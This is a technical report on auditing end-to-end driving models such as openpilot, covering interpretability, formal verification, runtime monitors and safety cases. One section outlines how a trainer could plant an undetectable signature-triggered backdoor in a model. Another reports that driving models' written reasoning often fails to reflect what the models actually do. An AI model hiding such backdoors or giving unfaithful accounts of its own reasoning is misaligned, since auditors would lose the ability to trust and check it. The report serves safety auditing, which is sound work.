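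z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · x)), x̂ = W_dec · z

TopK keeps the k largest entries, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Ideally each entry in z then stands for one thing, such as a red light. Nobody labels the entries during training, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined the internal features of a planner that uses a single front camera. They trained it on 250,000 samples of Waymo's public data. The planner proposes 50 paths covering the next five seconds and picks the one with the best predicted score. The features fell into four groups, and the team could tell from the most active group whether the planned route went left, right or straight on, with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

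The route instruction was one of the planner's inputs, so finding it inside the network shows only that the method can recover something known to be there. The team also found that the camera image accounted for 14 per cent of the features' variation by itself and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the route and the car's recent motion.

In a harder test, the team edited images to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Then they turned up each of those features and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that responds to red lights also causes braking, its response to the edit and its effect on braking should have the same sign. The signs matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained about 3 per cent of the variation in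 its effect on braking. An auditor who finds a "red light" feature therefore can't assume that it makes the car stop. All of these tests used recorded data, so the planner's choices never affected its later inputs.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) came closer to findings an auditor could use. In one planner, removing the rear camera's images left the features unchanged, so the camera apparently contributed nothing. In another, features that responded to a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars ahead often stop at lights. An auditor could test that planner at a red light with no car in front, though the study doesn't report such a test. Black-box testing could have found the unused camera just as well, by covering it, but would have taken much longer to lead an auditor to the traffic-light test.

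They also switched off three suspicious features, and the planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the score from 0.524, so the gain over the original planner was smaller. The car also made less progress. Attribution maps can mislead. In the same study, one planner's maps tended to highlight the centre of the image because of how the network was built, whatever the feature represented. A feature for lighting or the car's own speed doesn't correspond to any particular place in the image.

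In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevented two simulated collisions by editing features in a driving model. They chose both scenes because the model was already known to crash in them. The edits were also large, at 2.5 and 10 times the size of the activity they modified.

None of the three studies predicted a failure that testing had missed. A simple experiment could test whether a method can do this. An auditor would use the features to predict which kinds of scene the model will fail on, run those scenes in a simulator, and compare the failure rate with that of scenes an experienced tester picked without examining the network.

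The methods are more promising for explaining a crash that has already happened. They could help show whether the crashes NHTSA is investigating were perception failures or planning failures. With the recordings and the right release, an auditor can first check the vision network's output for cars ahead. In Chill mode that may be enough to answer the question, because the hand-written rule uses that output. In Experimental mode the auditor can also train a probe on the scene description that the vision network passes to the policy network. If the probe finds the vehicle there, the policy network probably received the information but didn't use it. The auditor can test this by strengthening the signal and seeing whether the car brakes. Failing to find the vehicle is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read.

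### Written reasoning and the path the car takes

Some newer driving models write a sentence or more about what they will do before they output a path. If this text explained the driving, it would save an auditor a lot of work. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether it does on four models. They edited the text while keeping the images the same, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and blanked out the cameras for comparison.

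In AutoVLA, a driving model, negating the decision stated in the text moved the path by less than 2 centimetres on average. Rewriting the decision more freely moved it 20 centimetres, deleting the text moved it 45 centimetres, and blanking the cameras moved it 2.4 metres. In 187 of the 202 scenes where the text specified left or right, the path ended on that side. The text usually described the path correctly but had little influence on it. The text and the path probably both came from the same images and driving instructions.

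NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its text had a larger effect, up to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, but the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes (46 per cent). That figure may slightly understate how often the path matched the text, because the team judged direction by where the path ended. A small nudge to the left on a right-hand bend would therefore count as a contradiction.

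*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the reasoning text had even less influence in Alpamayo 1.5. The study inserted instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate into the reasoning for the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's motion history. The studies disagree about whether the text has a small effect or none, but both found that the images matter far more.

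According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), generating long text takes too long for real-time driving, so some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features. openpilot's networks write no reasoning, so its auditors can't mistake such text for an explanation of the path. Auditors of systems that do write reasoning should treat it as one more output to test.

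### Proving something about every image in a set

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof. Suppose a neuron multiplies a pixel's brightness by 3, and the brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6. The result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Bound propagation repeats this calculation through every layer, which requires the network's weights, and ends with a range that must contain the steering output. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower.

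Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to four small steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, on two simulated roads at a constant 20 mph. They rendered each camera position twice, in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then covers every value of s at once. To decide how much steering error was acceptable, the team started from the 0.668 metres between the side of the car and the edge of the lane. A steering error δ that lasts for time T moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by v²T²δ/(2L), so the largest tolerable error is

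δ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The team set T to 1.85 seconds after watching when cars began to leave the lane on one of the roads, so this part of the argument rests on measurement, not proof. The tolerance also shrinks with the square of the speed, and at 30 m/s the same formula allows less than a tenth of a degree.

They tried to prove that no mixture of fog or darkness strengths along the route could push the average steering error above this limit. On one road, all six informative verdicts matched what happened when the car drove, and on the other, four of six did. In the remaining two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed, because the network's average error could exceed the limit if the fog or darkness varied between positions in the worst possible way.

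Ghalan and colleagues also report a possible failure between test conditions. A network trained only in clear weather had an average error of 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog, but went just over the limit at 41 per cent strength. The team uses the 41 per cent result to explain why the car left its lane on every foggy lap, but this is doubtful because those laps used full-strength fog. A likelier cause is the averaging, which lets a long error to the left on one bend cancel an error to the right on another. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so it isn't known whether the proof revealed a failure that testing had missed.

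openpilot is a much larger problem. The smaller networks in the study took in 7,056 numbers per image (84 × 28 × 3), while the openpilot network that Chen and colleagues examined took in 393,216 per step. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that formal verification of large driving networks is far less developed than benchmarking.

A bigger obstacle than the network's size may be that a proof needs an exact description of the images it covers, and no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a stopped car ahead. The car may be a white van at 40 metres or a police car half hidden behind a barrier at 120 metres, in any light. The usual shortcut is to take one photograph and let every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is large enough to include the same scene at night, the set also includes images that no camera could produce,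 and probably some in which the car has vanished. A single image also doesn't show whether a car is stopped, because that takes several frames and the speed of the car carrying the camera.

An auditor could use a renderer to define the set of car images, with distance, colour and lighting as adjustable numbers, and try to prove that the network brakes for every image in the set. The proof would cover only rendered cars, so, as with simulation, its value on the road would depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

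### Planted faults that the weights don't reveal

The faults discussed so far were accidental. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) considered a trainer who deliberately hides a fault in the model, and proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The result for black-box access applies to any model. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, and a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing one by accident.

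Someone who reads the weights might notice such a check. But for certain training methods that use randomly generated features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from people who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

The white-box proof rules out a general promise that inspecting the weights will find every backdoor, though it doesn't cover deep networks trained the way comma.ai trains openpilot's and is no reason to suspect the company. It also limits what auditors can learn by planting flaws to test themselves. Finding a crude flaw, such as one that makes a retrained copy of the model ignore stopped vans, doesn't show that they would find one that an expert had hidden. An auditor could exclude this kind of tampering only by running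 the training with their own random numbers, or by supervising it closely enough to know where the numbers came from.

### What an auditor can claim with the weights

| Statement in an audit report | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| This release brakes too late for this van in low sun | Black-box access |
| A gradient search over glare and dirt found these 12 failures | Weights |
| The van was represented inside the network, but the policy network didn't act on it | Weights and the recording |
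| No blend of these clear and foggy images moves the steering by more than 0.84 degrees | Weights, and for now a small network |
| The failure came from wrong labels in the training data | Training pipeline |
| Retraining removed the cause, not just the known examples | Training pipeline, and the new weights |
| Nobody planted a trigger during training | Control over the training run |

The weights mostly help an auditor find failures and locate them within the network. They help much less in showing that no failures remain, because a gradient search can miss failures and a proof covers only the images that someone was able to describe.

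A developer who won't publish the weights can let an auditor examine them in a clean room, and the auditor can then make the same statements about the network as if the weights were public. But outsiders can't repeat the work, as they can with openpilot. This matters most when a search finds no failures, because someone with a better method might find one in the same weights a year later.

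## Adding an independent check on the model's decisions

If nobody can show that a driving model will brake for every stopped vehicle, a developer can add a second component that brakes when the model fails to. The auditor could leave the model mostly unexamined and concentrate on the second component, as long as it is simple enough to review and can overrule the model. openpilot's safety layer only blocks commands, so a run-time check that can apply the brakes must be a separate component with its own information about the road.

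### A capable controller, a trusted fallback and a switch

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for this. Control engineers developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines without having to trust them, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Normally, a capable controller whose behaviour isn't guaranteed runs the machine. A simpler fallback controller performs worse, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A monitor decides from moment to moment which one is in control. In a car, the capable controller would be the driving model, and the fallback might be a routine that brakes in the current lane. The monitor might switch to the fallback when the gap ahead is only just long enough to stop in.

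The hard part is deciding when the monitor should switch to the fallback, because switching too late makes a crash unavoidable and switching too early makes the car brake repeatedly in ordinary traffic. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that computes every position the car could reach in the next few moments and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle.

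Handing control back to the model is also awkward. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. That would be dangerous on a highway, because a car that brakes to a stop in its lane and stays there becomes the kind of obstacle that openpilot cars hit in the five crashes.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. Before accepting a command, their monitor checks that a safe escape plan would still exist afterwards. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. They proved the design safe and used it to prevent collisions between simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The monitor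 would work with a locked driving model because it needs no information about the inside of either controller, though it does need the positions of the other aircraft.

Car safety standards allow a similar division of labour. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets a developer split a requirement between two components. A simple monitor can meet the full D requirement while the complex function it checks needs only ordinary quality control, provided no single fault can disable both. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the same strategy for certifying controllers that engineers can't verify. They verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch instead.

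The letter grades apply only to malfunctions, though. ISO 21448 covers cases where a network fails to detect a lorry without malfunctioning. It has no grades to divide between components, so the developer has to justify the split case by case.

### Emergency braking with its own sensor

Many cars that run openpilot already have an independent check, automatic emergency braking (AEB). It detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. An older comma.ai page, *What is openpilot?*, says that openpilot preserves the car's AEB. On some early Toyotas, however, owners could unplug a factory unit so that openpilot controlled the speed, and an old openpilot README warns that this disabled AEB.

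The Honda and the two Toyotas in the crashes with public details were all models with AEB as standard. An auditor should find out whether AEB was on and whether it braked in each crash, since it can slow a car a lot even when it doesn't prevent the crash.

Nearly all new cars in the US now have AEB because 20 carmakers pledged to fit it, but even a weak system could meet the pledge. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The openpilot cars in Utah and Missouri were travelling much faster, at about 56 and 82 mph. Many current systems do much better than the pledge requires, and IIHS has since introduced tests at higher speeds.

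A federal rule would require far more. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and start braking automatically at up to 90 mph, as *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains. Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

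Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is easier to audit than a driving model because its task is narrow and there are standard tests for it. But outsiders can't read a carmaker's AEB code, and some of these systems use neural networks too. Some also use the same kind of sensor as openpilot. Chevrolet's *About Automatic and Enhanced Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a version that uses a camera and works between 5 and 50 mph.

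### A formula for the safe distance

A check can also apply a distance rule that anyone can read. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense rules such as "Do not hit someone from behind" into formulas that apply however the car makes its decisions.

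For a car following another, the rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, a_front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a_accel until then. After that, it brakes at a_brake. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_brake) − v_f² / (2·a_front)

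or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the check responds in half a second, and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². With openpilot's Toyota limits of 2.0 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking, the gap is

d = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/7 − 30²/16 ≈ 96 metres

The required gap is 3.2 seconds of driving. Few people leave so much room, and other cars would keep moving into it. The gap is long because openpilot brakes so gently. If the check could brake at 8 m/s², the gap would need to be only 19 metres. A distance rule is therefore practical on a busy highway only if the check is allowed to brake much harder than openpilot can, but harder braking also makes the check's mistakes more dangerous.

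Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always responds as the rule requires won't hit the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than a_front. A higher a_front makes the assumption safer but the required gap longer. At the extreme, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash, so the car can still be in one. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped vehicle. To be safe, a following car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 metres behind, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as too cautious for normal highway driving. RSS instead lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that assumption is wrong, the follower can hit the stopped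 vehicle without breaking any rule.

The formula also assumes that the distance and speed of the car ahead are known. If the check gets these values from the network that missed the stopped car, it will miss the car too.

### Conditions on what a network reports

An engineer can work out which perception errors the rest of the system tolerates, instead of trying to make perception reliable. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A hand-written controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

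1. The team built a simplified model of the controller and the plane's motion, with three bands of position (left, centre, right) and three of heading.
2. They confirmed that the system was safe if every estimate was correct, which ruled out faults in the controller itself.
3. They then let the network report anything at all, and the computer found every sequence of reports that could lead to a violation.
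4. The sequences that remained became the condition. Any network that meets it keeps the modelled plane safe, whatever is inside the network.

The condition allows plenty of mistakes. For example, if the plane is on the right and pointing further right, the controller must turn left. Three of the nine possible reports make it turn left, including one with the wrong position and one with the wrong heading.

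A monitor can check the condition while the plane moves, using only the network's outputs. It is small, with seven states for the coarse model and 301 for a finer one in which the network has 303 possible outputs. In the model, the plane starts from a known place and each command has exactly one result, so the sequence of outputs determines where the plane really is. The monitor can therefore catch a wrong position without another sensor. On a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip would gradually make the calculated position wrong.

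The system is safe in the model, but it aborts whenever the network breaks the condition. The team estimated how often this would happen from the network's errors on 11,108 images. When the plane was left of centre, one version of the network classified it as central 68 per cent of the time. The probability of an abort approached 1 as a run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A car on a highway can't safely stop and wait for help the way a taxiing plane can.

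*GUARDIAN* (2026) instead tries to keep the vehicle moving safely. It calculates the range of positions a plane could be in, given a limit on how much someone has altered the camera's input, and corrects the steering to suit the whole range. This kept a simulated plane on the runway and took 0.032 seconds per step, fast enough for a system that steers ten times a second.

For openpilot, Păsăreanu and colleagues' method works best in Chill mode, where a written rule uses the network's estimate of the distance ahead. An auditor could calculate how large an error the rule tolerates at each speed and distance, then test the network against those limits. The method doesn't suit steering or Experimental mode, where the network produces the commands and there is no written controller to analyse.

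It also can't serve as a run-time check for stopped vehicles. A car's own commands contain a good deal of information about where the car is, but none about whether a lorry has stopped round the bend. If the network reports an empty lane, a monitor that receives only this report can't distinguish a clear road from a missed lorry, so it needs another source of information.

### Misleading openpilot on purpose

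*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* measured how much that other source matters. The team ran openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator and altered the network's outputs by amounts that earlier patch studies had reported, instead of painting patches on the road or on the car ahead. They added 10 to 38 metres to the estimated distance to the car ahead, changed the desired curvature by 3 per cent, or did both. openpilot drove at 50 mph towards slower traffic in six scenarios, including a sudden stop and a car cutting in.

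Each intervention was tested in 120 runs of each type of fault. With no intervention, every run ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The table gives the share of accidents that each intervention prevented.

| Intervention | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver, reacting in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| AEB using the falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
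| AEB with its own data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and copied panda limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, panda limits and AEB with its own data | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Learned backup controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

The increase from 19 to 100 per cent is the study's best evidence for giving a check its own sensor, because the AEB logic was the same in both cases and only the data differed. But the independent data had no injected faults, so the 100 per cent figure is for a sensor whose data is never corrupted.

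The simulated AEB also acted very early. By the study's formula, a car at 50 mph brakes at 90 per cent of full force when it is 5.9 seconds from a collision. If the car ahead is doing 30 mph, the gap at that point is about 53 metres, and most drivers would still be closing in normally. The study doesn't report how often this AEB would brake when nothing was wrong.

AEB can't steer, so it did much less against false curvature. It still prevented about 40 per cent of those accidents, because the car often sped towards the vehicle ahead and AEB stopped it before it left the lane. An alert driver did better, preventing 78 per cent with a reaction time of 1 second, but only 40 per cent with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds.

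A check can cause accidents of its own. The learned backup controller received correct data and prevented nearly all the forward collisions that false distances would have caused, but in 66 per cent of those runs the car left its lane instead.

Interventions can also interfere with each other. When both outputs were false, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but adding the panda limits and AEB reduced this to between 50 and 52 per cent. The study attributes the drop to AEB, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver. However, the driver and the panda limits without AEB prevented only 38 per cent, so adding AEB to them helped, and the limits seem to have caused the drop. The simulation may have applied the limits to the driver's actions as well, which would be unrealistic because the panda can't restrict how a driver uses the pedals. Testing the driver with AEB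 but without the limits would show whether AEB also reduces the driver's effectiveness.

Some production cars let the driver override automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, AEB stops braking if the driver steers sharply or accelerates hard. This lets a driver who has seen a way to avoid the crash take it, but a driver who hits the accelerator in a panic also cancels the braking.

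### When the model and the check miss the same car

Suppose the driving model misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and the check misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the model's misses also defeat the check for a common reason, such as low sun shining into both cameras. The check still misses one in 100 of the rest, so the combined rate is

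1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200

The check now makes the system about nine times safer, not 100 times. Building a better check hardly helps unless it reduces the overlap:

| Model's misses that also defeat the check | Check's miss rate on the rest | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
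| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for overlap with a factor c. Joint failures may be at most c times as frequent as they would be if the systems failed independently. They propose three separately built sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has a probability p of missing a danger, and the same probability of reporting a false one, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 6cp². With p at 1 in 100,000 per hour and c = 1, that bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets their target of one. With c = 10.9, as in the example, the bound is 6.5.

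They argue that c should be small because different sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects mislead radar but not cameras. This is plausible for weather but less convincing for stopped vehicles, because the software behind many car radars ignores stationary echoes. Bridges, signs and barriers produce these echoes constantly, and a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable. So the overlap in failures could be greatest in the situation NHTSA is investigating.

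An auditor can measure the overlap by running the check on scenes in which the model missed a vehicle. If the check also misses the vehicle in 10 of 100 such scenes, the true share probably lies between 5 and 18 per cent. But if the model misses one vehicle per 1,000 approaches, finding 100 misses takes about 100,000 approaches. Most of these would have to come from a simulator, which must reproduce the weaknesses of both sensors. The auditor also has to repeat the measurement for each new driving model, even if the check is unchanged, because the new model will miss different vehicles.

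### Braking for nothing

A check that brakes more readily misses fewer obstacles but also brakes more often for ones that aren't there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these false obstacles "ghosts" and point out that they can also be dangerous if the car brakes hard at speed with another car close behind.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet drives 100 million miles a year. The check brakes for an obstacle that isn't there once every 10,000 miles, or 10,000 times a year. The driving model makes a dangerous mistake once every million miles, or 100 times a year. If nobody is watching the road, a check that caught every mistake would prevent 100 crashes a year. It would be worth having unless more than 1 in 100 of its false alarms led to an equally bad crash.

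At Level 2, if the supervising driver corrects all but one in 200 of the model's mistakes, the same check prevents one crash every two years, and the break-even point falls to one bad crash per 20,000 ghosts. A supervised system therefore needs a check with far fewer false alarms than a driverless one does. The comparison slightly understates the check's value, because being hit from behind after sudden braking is usually less serious than driving into a stopped lorry at full speed.

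Developers can reduce the trade-off by warning the driver first and braking in stages. They can also require two sensors to agree before the car brakes hard. This filters out many false detections, but the car then won't brake hard if either sensor misses a real obstacle.

Regulators face the same choice on a larger scale. NHTSA estimated that its AEB rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The head of the carmakers' trade group replied that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", as Harris and colleagues report. NHTSA has now proposed delaying the rule and asked for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Driver frustration also matters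 for safety, because drivers can turn off AEB that annoys them.

False braking is much easier to measure than missed braking. A developer can install the check with its connection to the brakes disabled and record each time it would have braked. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without a false alarm would rule out a rate above one in 10,000 miles with 95% confidence, and a fleet of openpilot's size could cover that distance in a day. The same recordings would contain very few stopped vehicles that the driving model had missed, so the auditor still has to stage the obstacles to measure missed braking.

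## Evidence a developer can give without publishing the model

A developer can keep its driving model secret and still let outsiders check some claims about it. It might show the secret material to a few people under contract, or use cryptography to prove a narrow fact about a file that nobody else sees. Regulators and courts can also demand evidence that the developer would rather keep private. Most carmakers' secret material includes the model's weights, but anyone can download comma.ai's driving model, so its secret material is the training code, the world model, the driving data and most of the internal test results.

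### Inspection under a secrecy agreement

In a confidential inspection, an auditor signs a secrecy agreement and then works with the weights, the data or the developer's own test results, often in a clean room. The agreement determines what the auditor may publish. If that is only a verdict, the public has to trust it without seeing the evidence.

Most of what an outsider needs would give away very little. A rival learns almost nothing about a network from the statement that it failed to brake in 4 of 3,000 approaches to a stopped van in low sun. Before starting work, an auditor should therefore secure the right to publish:

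- the exact version tested, the claim and the pass mark
- the number of runs and failures in each situation
- any file, record or person the developer refused access to
- who paid, and whether the developer could delay or change the report

When a developer shares its test data, outsiders can redo the statistics, question the choice of test situations and repeat some of the tests on a car they buy. They still can't tell whether the developer shared all its data. The auditor can reduce the risk of missing data by picking records at random from a full index, though the developer usually prepares the index too.

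At comma.ai, an inspector could find out what the ground-truth fixes for slow lead cars in version 0.10 corrected from the old and new labels and some conversations with staff. Customers' video would stay private. This would probably take far less work than trying to infer the answer from the weights.

### What the Dutch regulator published about Tesla

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, on 10 April 2026 after examining it for more than 18 months. RDW saw much that outsiders can't, so its review is a good test of what confidential inspection gives the public.

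RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and how Tesla collected the data. But the explanation doesn't list the situations tested, the pass marks or the number of failures.

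Covering 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours would mean averaging 600 km/h, so most of that distance must have come from other driving, presumably Tesla's. Even if there were no fatal crashes in that distance, about 1.1 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 270 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so RDW can't have based a conclusion about deaths on the crash record.

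In its own European study, Tesla had too few miles to compare crash rates, so it compared behavior such as honking, hard braking and use of the indicators, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. The study also compared Tesla's professional test drivers with ordinary owners, so a difference could come from the drivers.

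After the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words. If that means no fatal crashes, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate falls to about 20 per 100 million miles. But RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of incident the statement rules out.

RDW first said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems, then in June said it was "at least as safe". It gave no data for either statement, as Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* points out. RDW says releasing details would expose Tesla's trade secrets. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor who has worked on European rules for automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to keep the testing details and results secret. He has a strong case,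 because a count of failures in each situation doesn't reveal how a network works.

Emails that Reuters obtained show how a developer can use secrecy to bargain. In April 2025, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company couldn't provide more information until RDW clarified how it would keep a certain document from the public. Tesla also pressed RDW to scale back the review and disputed a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). RDW says that it decides for itself what to withhold and that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment. That may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the assessment.

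Some useful facts emerged once other regulators saw part of the evidence. Norway's road authority said the Dutch data differed from the figures on Tesla's website, which make the cars look safer. France and Germany objected to how the system handles speed and driver attention. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla then tightened driver monitoring and let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10 per cent, down from 50 per cent. A second inspector with different priorities can therefore be useful even if neither inspector publishes much.

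In June the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, urged ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered the council's questions. RDW's general manager had told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," as quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

### A safety case for stopped vehicles

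A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer starts with one claim and splits it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The writer also records the assumptions and, in a good safety case, whatever could prove the argument wrong.

Suppose comma.ai claimed that, on highways at up to 30 m/s, a given release in Chill mode on a given Toyota hits a stopped vehicle in its lane in no more than one in a million approaches. The argument might look like this:

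| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the vehicle at least 150 metres away in 999 of 1,000 approaches | Recorded and staged approaches, sorted by light, weather and type of vehicle | Too few police cars or half-hidden vehicles in the tests |
| After detecting it, the car stops in time within the braking limit | Review of the following-distance rule, simulation, track tests | A steep downhill slope |
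| When the network misses the vehicle, the driver brakes in time in 999 of 1,000 cases | Studies of drivers who have used the system for months | Drivers who have stopped watching the road |
| The car runs the version tested | Identification of the model and safety code on the device | A fork |
| comma.ai learns about failures on the road | Uploaded recordings and crash reports | Devices that are offline or banned from its servers |

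If the second claim holds, the two rates multiply to give one in a million. An outsider can gather evidence for the second claim from openpilot's published code, and for much of the first claim by running the public weights. comma.ai has most of the evidence for the last claim.

The claim about the driver looks like the weakest part. At 30 m/s, a driver who waits for openpilot to brake has about 0.9 seconds to realise that it won't, so succeeding 999 times in 1,000 would be remarkable. Without that claim, the network would have to detect a stopped vehicle in all but one of a million approaches. Writing out the argument shows how much of the safety depends on the driver, which readers could easily miss in a long list of test results.

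Three standards ask for arguments of this kind:

- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement and calls for an independent assessment of it. It lists topics that the case must address but doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a Level 2 developer can only borrow the method.
- **ISO 21448**, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, does apply to Level 2. The developer identifies conditions that trigger failures, such as low sun, tests the known ones, searches for unknown ones and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.
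- **ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and asks for an argument about the AI component itself, including its data. An assessor using it at comma.ai would ask how the company checks its ground truth, where several of openpilot's past faults began.

None of the three requires the developer to publish the argument. Typically, the developer's engineers and an assessor see everything, while the public gets an outline at most. For example, Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has published the structure of its safety case. Outsiders can check such an outline for missing claims but can't judge the evidence. Most of the cost is skilled staff time, and it recurs because a new driving model undermines much of the old evidence.

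The main objection to a safety case is that the developer writes it. The developer chooses the claim, the evidence and which doubts to mention, and its engineers have usually concluded that the system is safe before they start writing. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry examined the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. It found that this assumption of safety had led to a very poor safety case. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, yet the work was accepted as finished.

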